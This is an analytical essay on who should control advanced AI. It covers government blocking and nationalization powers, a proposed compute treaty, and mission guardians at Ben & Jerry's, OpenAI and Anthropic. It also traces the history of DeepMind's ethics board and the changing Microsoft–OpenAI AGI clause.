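Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. This would give Congress a plan to consider before an emergency, but would not itself authorise the government to take over a company. President Truman lacked that legal authority when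 he seized the steel mills in 1952.

The European Union has already enacted a blocking power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power covers only access to the European market, so a company could still train the model in another country and use it there.

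Only an international agreement could close that gap. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction, proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, and its members would monitor large collections of AI chips. Developers could no longer decide for themselves whether to exceed that limit, but the treaty wouldn't give the technology to anyone else. A state that feared its rivals would therefore have less to fear from signing than if the treaty created a single international laboratory, though it would still have to trust the monitoring.

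State ownership has gained some political support since the Intel deal. International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026) reports that some Democrats see potential in government stakes, while others object to how the administration negotiated its deals and chose the companies. The public is more doubtful. In a July poll reported in International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026), almost half of Americans thought partial government ownership of American companies was a bad idea.

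### Whether a state can be trusted with the power

Critics can cite the U.S. Steel share as an example of political misuse. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, said that Trump "has assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", as Newsio reports. People who like how one president uses a veto may dislike how the next one does. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law, as Portside reports, that the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card".

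*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* offers the fullest defence. It notes that the government can obtain a golden share only if the company consents, and that earlier national security agreements contained many of the same terms. It also argues that a golden share is more flexible. An ordinary agreement might forbid a company to close a plant under any circumstances, whereas the holder of a golden share can consider the company's reasons and allow the closure. This flexibility is useful when nobody can foresee which decisions will matter, as is surely true of AI.

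The companies' consent is a weaker defence than it sounds, because refusing the share would have lost them a deal worth nearly $15 billion. Flexibility also requires someone to check how the government uses it, and American law provides little oversight. According to the same article, the president decides what counts as a threat to national security, and courts cannot review his finding. They can hear constitutional challenges and review the terms of the agreement, but they would judge those terms against a threat that the president has defined. The Belgian share survived in Europe because its minister had to give specific reasons that a court could examine. A blocking power over AI could include the same requirement without making the government prove an imminent catastrophe.

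The fear of expropriation can also reduce investment, even if expropriation never happens. Suppose Dunmore's investors expect the company to be worth $100 billion if fusion works, and a law lets the government buy it at that point for $40 billion. If they see a 25 percent chance that the government will do so, success is worth $85 billion to them on average, and they will invest less at the start. Some may back a fusion company in another country instead. Reuben Miller, an analyst quoted by the Herald-Star (2025), supported the Nippon Steel purchase but warned that golden shares could discourage foreign investment if companies feared having to take the government as a partner. Intel, which earned 76 percent of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, warned that having the U.S. government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions.

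The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but the government and the owners would disagree about the value of a company that had just built AGI. Fixing a price or a formula in advance, as the Intel warrant does, would let investors plan for a takeover. Investors would lose even less if the government held only a narrow veto, such as the power to stop one training run. Developers might reasonably prefer that known power to the unknown measures a frightened government would otherwise adopt.

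Concentration of power is the most serious objection, and paying a fair price does not address it. Governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could replace enough of these people to let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. A trigger that gave a head of government the strongest AI as soon as it became that capable would make such a seizure easier. Leaving the AI with a company carries the same risk, because executives could also use it to seize power, and voters cannot remove them. But a company is normally subject to a government, and a government that took over the AI would control both it and the army.

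The power to stop a model is much less useful to a would-be autocrat than the power to run one. A government that could only halt training would never receive the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so could not use them against its opponents. It could still favour a friendly developer by blocking that company's rivals. This would be harder if a court had to approve the block within days and the legislature had to vote to extend it, though both checks would be weaker in a country where one party controls every branch of government. An international body could go further by capping each member's votes, as Intelsat did at 40 percent. But its members would have to agree on when to use the power, and the slowest might take too long to keep up with the technology.

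## The objection that guardians of a mission do harm

Trustees with no money at stake lose nothing by turning down a profitable product. Supporters of mission trusts see this as the trustees' great advantage over creditors and shareholders, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see it as a danger. They use the term "investor-overriding guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its shareholders' wishes. Their objection applies to any trigger that gives control to such guardians, however good its threshold is.

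Critics usually say guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the goodwill of its founders and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. Directors who answer to shareholders can expect to lose their seats if they wreck the company, but guardians answer to nobody, so they can make a terrible mistake, or take up a private cause, and stay in office. The company also can't pay them for good results, because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to tie a bonus to.

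Guardians exist partly to give up profit, so harm to investors would not by itself prove that the arrangement had failed. But Fried and Reiter argue that in two of the three companies they count as having had such guardians, the guardians hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They call this "double trouble".

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed progressive politics into the business. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board of 11 on which it filled only two seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and nobody could remove one of them unless a majority of the nine asked. The board was responsible for the social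 mission, the brand and charitable giving, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of everything else, including finances, operations and the choice of chief executive.

Unilever and the board kept their quarrels private for about 20 years. The board says that in 2008 it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by objecting that closing it would go against the mission. If so, the board did what the founders had hoped, at a cost Unilever could bear.

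The board and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger's company had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The board wanted the West Bank sales to end. Zinger could not easily stop them, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on where they are. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position.

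Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside the mission, which covered issues such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The company's articles also call the mission "nonpartisan". But the same passage includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", so the directors' reading was not absurd. A mission that broad will support many causes, including some its drafters did not foresee.

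### How much the decision cost Unilever

Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, which is a reason to check the paper's account of the damage. The largest figure in that account is the least well supported.

Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion very quickly. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the company also published disappointing results around then. The Business Insider report they cite, from three days after the announcement, attributes a 6 percent fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that fall was about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and says the shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. Those six months ended in January 2022, just as news of Unilever's failed bid for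 GSK's consumer health business was driving its shares down.

Other harms are easier to trace to the board. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotts of Israel. Gioino puts these holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, and other investors bought what the funds sold. Zinger and some shareholders sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. The activist investor Nelson Peltz told Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and later joined Unilever's board. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links his retirement to the GSK bid and Peltz's arrival.

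The decision hurt Unilever and took up a great deal of its managers' time, but the evidence does not show that it cost shareholders $10 billion.

### The override and the spin-off

In June 2022, Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name. The settlement let him sell the ice cream indefinitely, whereas he had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license.

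This was a serious defeat for the directors, who lost any future chance of stopping the sales. But Zinger had been selling in the West Bank for decades and would presumably have continued if the directors had done nothing, so the result was not quite the opposite of what they wanted. They also won some concessions when they settled their own lawsuit in December 2022. Unilever promised to buy from a Palestinian almond collective and to provide $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups. It then rejected the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, selected. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and the directors sued again in 2024.

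Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands in December 2025, creating The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this partly to escape the guardians, though they offer no direct evidence. During the spin-off, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and applied the limit retroactively, disqualifying Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees.

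The departed directors describe a campaign to "censor, intimidate and purge" the board, while Unilever says it followed the governance rules (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of their lawsuit. He held that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

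Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, quotes Cohen calling the appointments improper and a spokesperson saying they followed the merger agreement. Neerman (2026) reports in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* that the founders have since tried to separate the brand from Magnum. Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December, according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*.

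Fried and Reiter call these guardians "fully insulated" because the owner had no agreed way to dismiss them, yet a change to the bylaws disqualified three of them. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the change is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone acted as though the directors were unaccountable. That is a fair reply about the harm to Unilever, but a founder who wants to protect a mission could reasonably conclude that the guardians had too little protection. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)* blames the parent company, arguing that an unchecked owner can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose and should owe it legal duties.

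### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power than Ben & Jerry's directors, because it fully controlled the for-profit company. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, AI researcher Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo. The sixth member, board chair Greg Brockman, left in protest.

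Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the for-profit, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before it happened. It and other investors pressed for his return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was alarming, but OpenAI had warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

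On 19 November the board stood by its dismissal of Altman and hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. So did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier.

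The following night, the board gave in and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley agreed to leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman became a director again in March 2024.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe because its directors dismissed Altman. Altman returned, most of the guardians left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start rival companies. The case for "double trouble" is more speculative here than at Ben & Jerry's. Murati had asked for Altman's return and did not leave until the following September, so the dismissal may have had little to do with her departure. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can also work on safety elsewhere. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, perhaps simply disliking Altman.

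Evidence about those motives emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino, although the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. Their testimony supports the reason the board gave in 2023. The former directors have an interest in defending their decision, but their account fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

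If the directors were right that Altman had not been candid with them, the crisis is weaker evidence against guardians in particular. Fried and Reiter doubt that a board answerable to investors would have caused it. But investors also need honest information from a chief executive, so their directors might have dismissed Altman too, though they would probably have consulted Microsoft first.

### Why the board had to give way

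No court or vote took away the OpenAI directors' legal authority, but they did not control the people and money that the company depended on. Employees were free to resign, and Microsoft had the means to hire them all.

Once enough people seemed ready to leave, the others had more reason to join them. Many employees were paid partly in stock, and those who stayed after 700 colleagues left would have held shares in a company with almost no staff. Even an employee who agreed with the board could therefore have had good reason to sign the letter.

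A walkout would threaten Dunmore less. If its trust dismissed the chief executive and the engineers resigned, the company would still own its reactors, and a rival would need years to build its own, so the trust might outlast the protest. The trust would be in a much weaker position before the first reactor worked, when most of Dunmore's value was in what its engineers knew.

Ben & Jerry's guardians failed without a staff walkout, because employees reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. The directors could decide what the company should say, but the chief executive could change the announcement before it was posted on the website. In both companies, the guardians had the right to make decisions but depended on other people to carry them out.

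Even a veto that staff accept may not achieve much. If one developer's guardians stop a dangerous project, engineers can take the idea to another company, or a competitor can build the same thing. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two firms are unlikely to do society much good. Of their arguments, this may be the most troubling one for supporters of voluntary triggers, since it applies even to guardians who choose wisely. The argument is weaker when the guarded company is well ahead of its rivals, because a delay there could give everyone more time.

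Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson from their defeat, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that AI firms must not govern themselves. An engineer could not escape a government's rules by moving to a domestic rival.

### A trust that investors can dismiss

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, as it stood before the company's listing, because it included what they call a "kill switch", the investors' power to override the trust. Fried told Gioino that guardians "don't want to be thrown out" and would back off if investors strongly objected. The guardians could still push the company in their preferred direction, but not too far.

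One worry is that investors would dismiss the trustees just when the public needed them. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back if humanity really were at risk, because they would either agree with the trustees or fear public criticism and government intervention. Investors would then use the switch mainly against unreasonable trustees.

This expectation can fail even when everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and its trustees want to delay a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The delay would remove the risk but cost the company $20 billion.

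| | Expected loss avoided by delaying | Cost of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| The company's investors | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Everyone else | $100 billion | $0 |

Delay is the right choice for society, but investors who consider only their shares in this company would rather dismiss the trustees. Investors might still accept the delay, because the wider damage would affect all of them personally and would reduce the value of any shares they own in other companies. But the example makes this more likely by assuming that everyone accepts the 1 percent figure. In practice, investors would have a forecast of the $20 billion, while people would disagree about the risk.

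The investors might never need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose would drop their objection. To outsiders, it would look as if the trustees and investors had agreed. A decade without open conflict at Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement had worked. Fried told Gioino that nobody has tested the switch, and the paper acknowledges that the switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society".

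A defender of mission control can go further and say that guardians matter only when investors disagree with them. Cohen made a similar point about Ben & Jerry's when he asked whether it would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". Even a trust that investors can dismiss has some use, because an attempt to dismiss it may force a public argument, and a minority of sympathetic shareholders could block the vote. Such a trust can probably stop managers from being careless, but it is much less likely to stop something that most investors badly want.

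### Three companies

Only two of the three companies in the sample had guardians whom investors had no agreed way to dismiss. Both had a crisis, but two cases are too few to show much about how often such arrangements fail. If only a quarter of them ended in crisis, two crises in two cases would still have a 1 in 16 chance. Ben & Jerry's also went about 21 years before its public break. Fried and Reiter do not compare these records with how often ordinary boards damage their companies, or with the harm ordinary companies do to outsiders, which guardians are supposed to prevent.

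The sample is small partly because it excludes Bosch and Patagonia, which have mission-driven controllers but no outside investors. It also excludes the chocolate maker Hershey, controlled by a trust that supports a school, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation that pays for medical research and other good causes. The trust and the foundation rely on company profits, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders.

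These exclusions make sense in a study of sharp conflict between mission and profit, but they leave out some long-lived successes. Hershey and Novo Nordisk suggest that self-appointed controllers can coexist with investors when their mission needs the company to make money. These examples offer little help to an AI developer whose guardians may have to stop its most profitable product.

Fried and Reiter are less certain about the effect on society than on investors. They write that they do not know whether fully insulating OpenAI's guardians is good for the public, but they predict that few companies will choose such guardians in future. Gioino reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure at their new companies. The two founders may have learned from 2023 that guardians do harm, or only that investors and employees can defeat them.

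## Whether the parties keep the bargain: clauses that turn on reaching AGI

Before a trigger fires, the parties who agreed to it can agree to drop it. This can happen more quietly than the public fight that OpenAI's directors lost over power they already held. Google and DeepMind, and later Microsoft and OpenAI, reportedly signed contracts about what would happen to AGI once somebody built it. As far as outsiders know, neither contract ever transferred anything. Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed most or all of their clause, and outsiders don't know what happened to DeepMind's agreement.

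### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, so Hassabis could bargain. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind access to Google's money and computers while preserving its independence.

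Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* describes the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies signed before Google bought DeepMind. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of a panel, the Ethics Board. This account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

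If the account is right, the agreement specified a right to be transferred and who would hold it. Nobody has published how it defined AGI, who would verify that AGI had been reached, or how the agreement could be amended. With the founders on the panel, the trigger would have left much of the control with people who already ran DeepMind, so its main effect would have been to keep Google from controlling AGI.

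The sale weakened that protection. DeepMind's founders could refuse any term they disliked before it, but afterwards Google was the only shareholder, and whoever signed for DeepMind ultimately answered to Google. Unless the contract gave the Ethics Board its own right to refuse changes, Google could in effect change it alone. The founders still had some informal power, because many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google and might have left with him. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and depended on its parent company to cover such losses.

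Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business in 2018 was a bad sign for bargains of this kind. Two years earlier, Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and had set up an independent panel to review the division's work. When Google decided to absorb the division, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The division lost its independence, though the promise about data may have survived, since DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent. One panel member had already quit, reportedly because he thought the panel was for show, though the panel's head defended its work.

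DeepMind's talks with Google about greater independence failed in 2021. The Verge, summarising a Wall Street Journal report that May, wrote that a different board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Journal's report did not mention what had happened to the original Ethics Board. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google cancelled the agreement, ignored it or kept it without using it.

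DeepMind's independence was still in dispute five years later. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers worried that a reshuffle and the loss of Hassabis could break down the firewall between DeepMind and Google. Google replied that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy, but freedom to choose research projects is much less than control over AGI.

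### The AGI clause in five versions

OpenAI's AGI clause is better documented, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit made the original contract public. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording as it changed. The table adds reports about the parts the companies kept private.

| Version | Threshold | Verifier | What happens at the threshold | Who gained from the version |
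|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI | OpenAI kept AGI; Microsoft got a licence to earlier technology |
| 2023 (reported) | The same, plus the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Unclear | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI | Microsoft, because the threshold was harder to reach |
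| October 2025 | AGI, which the announcement does not define | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses exclusivity, research rights and its revenue share, but keeps models and products until 2032 | Microsoft got AGI; OpenAI got more freedom |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither |
| April 2026 | None for payments or for the licence to models and products | None needed for these | Dates and a payment cap apply instead | Both |

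In July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' contract, published as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, took its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's charter.

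OpenAI had secured the right to keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest investor, if its board decided that it had built AGI. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped returns, saying "bye" and carrying on without them. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

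Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, which gave it more to lose, and the companies reportedly added a financial test to their agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the original definition, so outperforming humans would no longer be enough. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

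The new test changed the clause's purpose. The 2019 version would have ended Microsoft's rights once the technology became powerful enough. The 2023 version also required the technology to be able to pay the early investors everything they were due, much as a lender keeps its claim on a house until the owner pays off the mortgage. An AI could become dangerous long before it could earn that much.

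The $100 billion threshold might have risen over time. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, shown at the Musk trial, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. According to GeekWire, a footnote described an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025, which supports earlier press accounts of a rising profit cap. If the AGI threshold rose at the same rate as the investors' maximum returns, it would have reached about $249 billion by 2029.

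One of The Information's sources also said that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That would have made the clause almost useless for the rest of the decade. This account is hard to reconcile with the trial testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added those rights. Sworn testimony is the better evidence, though the full 2023 contract would be better still.

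In 2025 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to let it keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI, and OpenAI wanted Microsoft to support its restructuring, on which billions of dollars from SoftBank depended. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

They settled in October. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights, architecture and the code for running and finetuning models. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft could therefore keep using and adapting OpenAI's models, but it would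 lose access to the methods for making better ones.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, presumably limits on the computing power used to train them. Computing power can be measured, but the thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so they restricted little at first.

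In return, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, release certain models openly and buy computing power without first offering the business to Microsoft. In exchange for these freedoms, it also committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

The expert panel was an improvement on the 2019 terms, under which OpenAI's own board would have decided whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because verification would end both Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. But the agreement that introduced the panel also gave Microsoft the post-AGI models, so the AGI decision would no longer have determined whether Microsoft could have AGI at all, only when some payments stopped. The announcement also didn't specify who would choose the experts.

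On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their October terms still applied, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Those terms stayed unchanged for only two more months.

OpenAI (2026) announced the next version of the agreement on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032, but OpenAI could now license the technology to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. Ars Technica wrote in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) that the phrase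 about technology progress appeared to refer to the AGI clause, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

He is almost certainly right about the money and the main licence. The research rights are less clear, because the April announcement covers only models and products. If the October terms for research still apply, a finding by the panel could end those rights before 2030.

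*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), dated 28 July, reports that the companies had revised their partnership "again". Every term in the article matches the April announcement, so it appears to be a late account of the same deal, not a further revision.

### Why both sides may want a trigger gone

Economists would expect two companies to renegotiate, or change their contract by consent, whenever both can gain. Suppose a developer has the right to withdraw its technology from an investor once it builds AGI. The right is worth $20 billion to the developer and costs the investor $60 billion. If the investor pays the developer $40 billion to cancel it, each will be $20 billion better off. Both would gain at any price between $20 billion and $60 billion.

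Now suppose the right also protects the public from $100 billion of harm, perhaps because the developer would release the technology more carefully than the investor would. The table compares everyone's position with what it would have been without the trigger.

| | Keep the trigger | Cancel it for $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +$20 billion | +$40 billion |
| Investor | −$60 billion | −$40 billion |
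| Public | +$100 billion | $0 |
| Total | +$60 billion | $0 |

Cancelling the trigger destroys $60 billion of value, yet the two companies that can cancel it both gain. If the public could bid, it would pay up to $100 billion to keep the trigger, more than the $60 billion the investor would pay to cancel it. But the public has no part in the negotiation. Each person has only a little at stake, most will never hear about the talks, and the contract gives none of them a say.

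The sale would fail if the developer cared enough about the public. If it counted each dollar of public harm as a 40-cent loss of its own, giving up the right would cost it $20 billion directly and another $40 billion for the harm to the public. The total, $60 billion, is the most the investor would pay, so a developer that cared any more would refuse. One that gave the public's losses the same weight as its own would want at least $120 billion.

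The companies' joint gain from cancelling, $40 billion here, also grows as the threshold gets closer. When AGI seemed ten times less likely, the gain might have been only $4 billion, which may not have justified a difficult negotiation and the publicity. For $40 billion, both companies will negotiate. Committing early makes the trigger easy to agree to, but it doesn't remove the later incentive to cancel it.

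Google might not have had to pay anything to break its bargain with DeepMind, because it already owned the other party to the contract. The main consequences for Google would have been the founders' anger and the departure of staff who sided with them.

### How well the argument fits OpenAI and Microsoft

Both companies agreed to remove the clause, and each received something in return. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by relying on it to develop technology Microsoft might otherwise have built. The clause put that access at risk just when Microsoft's products had come to depend on it.

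OpenAI should have been unusually reluctant to sell, because its charter gives it a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. It was supposed to count the public's $100 billion as well as its own $20 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit could have refused on the public's behalf, but it had little independence. It shared most of its directors with the company, and Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The October restructuring also gave the nonprofit a large stake in the company, whose main partner wanted the clause changed.

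The public had some representation in 2025 through the attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring. The resulting agreements also required OpenAI to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, the first report was due soon after September 2026, though much of the information needed to judge OpenAI's conduct remained private. The April 2026 announcement, which removed the clause's remaining effect on payments, mentions no regulator.

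The public's loss is the hardest number to defend. The AGI clause would only have kept Microsoft out, leaving one company in control of the technology instead of possibly two. It gave the public no vote, and OpenAI could still have sold AGI itself. People who trusted the nonprofit to restrain OpenAI would count keeping Microsoft out as a large benefit, but those who worried more about any single company controlling AGI might have been glad to see the clause go.

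Whatever the loss was, most of it happened in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. The press reported the end of the clause six months later, when little of it remained except terms on payments, research access and exclusivity. Ending the exclusivity may even have helped the public a little, because customers could now buy OpenAI's products from competing cloud companies.

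A different explanation for the April deal is that both companies were buying insurance. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and GeekWire relays a report that the new cap on those payments is $38 billion. Suppose OpenAI earned $400 billion in revenue by the end of 2030, and the cap covered only the payments on that revenue. Under the old terms, the total would have depended on when the panel verified AGI:

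| When the panel verifies AGI | Paid to Microsoft under the October terms | Paid under the April terms |
|---|---|---|
| After $100 billion of revenue | $20 billion | $38 billion |
| After $200 billion of revenue | $40 billion | $38 billion |
| Not by the end of 2030 | $80 billion | $38 billion |

Microsoft protected itself in case AGI arrived early or was successfully claimed early, and OpenAI avoided the risk of paying a fifth of its fast-growing revenue for years. Both had reason to do this even if neither was trying to escape a public obligation, and the public had little stake in how they divided this money.

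OpenAI also had a simpler reason to change the contract. Exclusivity was getting in its way. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses before the April amendment. Microsoft had added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of its Copilot products, so it had less reason to insist on being OpenAI's only outlet. The old exclusivity was due to last until AGI, so once the companies no longer wanted it, they no longer needed the threshold to set its end date.

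The companies said they amended the agreement because they needed predictability. That is believable, because a dispute over whether OpenAI had built AGI could have been ruinous for both of them. But predictability explains only why they would replace a vague threshold. They could have kept the trigger and chosen a clearer threshold, since they had already agreed on computing-power thresholds for Microsoft's own models.

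These explanations can all be true together, and the public record does not show what each company gave up for each term. The renegotiation argument fits October 2025 better than April 2026, because in October the companies traded away the one part of the clause that kept AGI from an investor. In both cases the clause lasted only as long as the companies found it useful, as an ordinary commercial contract is supposed to.

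### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI also made a unilateral promise about AGI in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first.

The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two ...". Once a rival project met this rough threshold, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This was an unusual offer for a company to make. If Dunmore had made the same promise, its engineers would have stopped work on their own reactor and helped a competitor finish one.

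The condition would have been very hard to apply. OpenAI would have had to estimate the chances of a rival whose best work was probably secret, then decide whether that rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. A confident company could also keep believing it would reach AGI first, and then the condition would never apply. If two suitable rivals each had a 60 percent chance of success, the charter gave no way to choose between them. OpenAI would have judged all this itself, and since no other party had signed the pledge, it could withdraw the pledge without anyone's consent.

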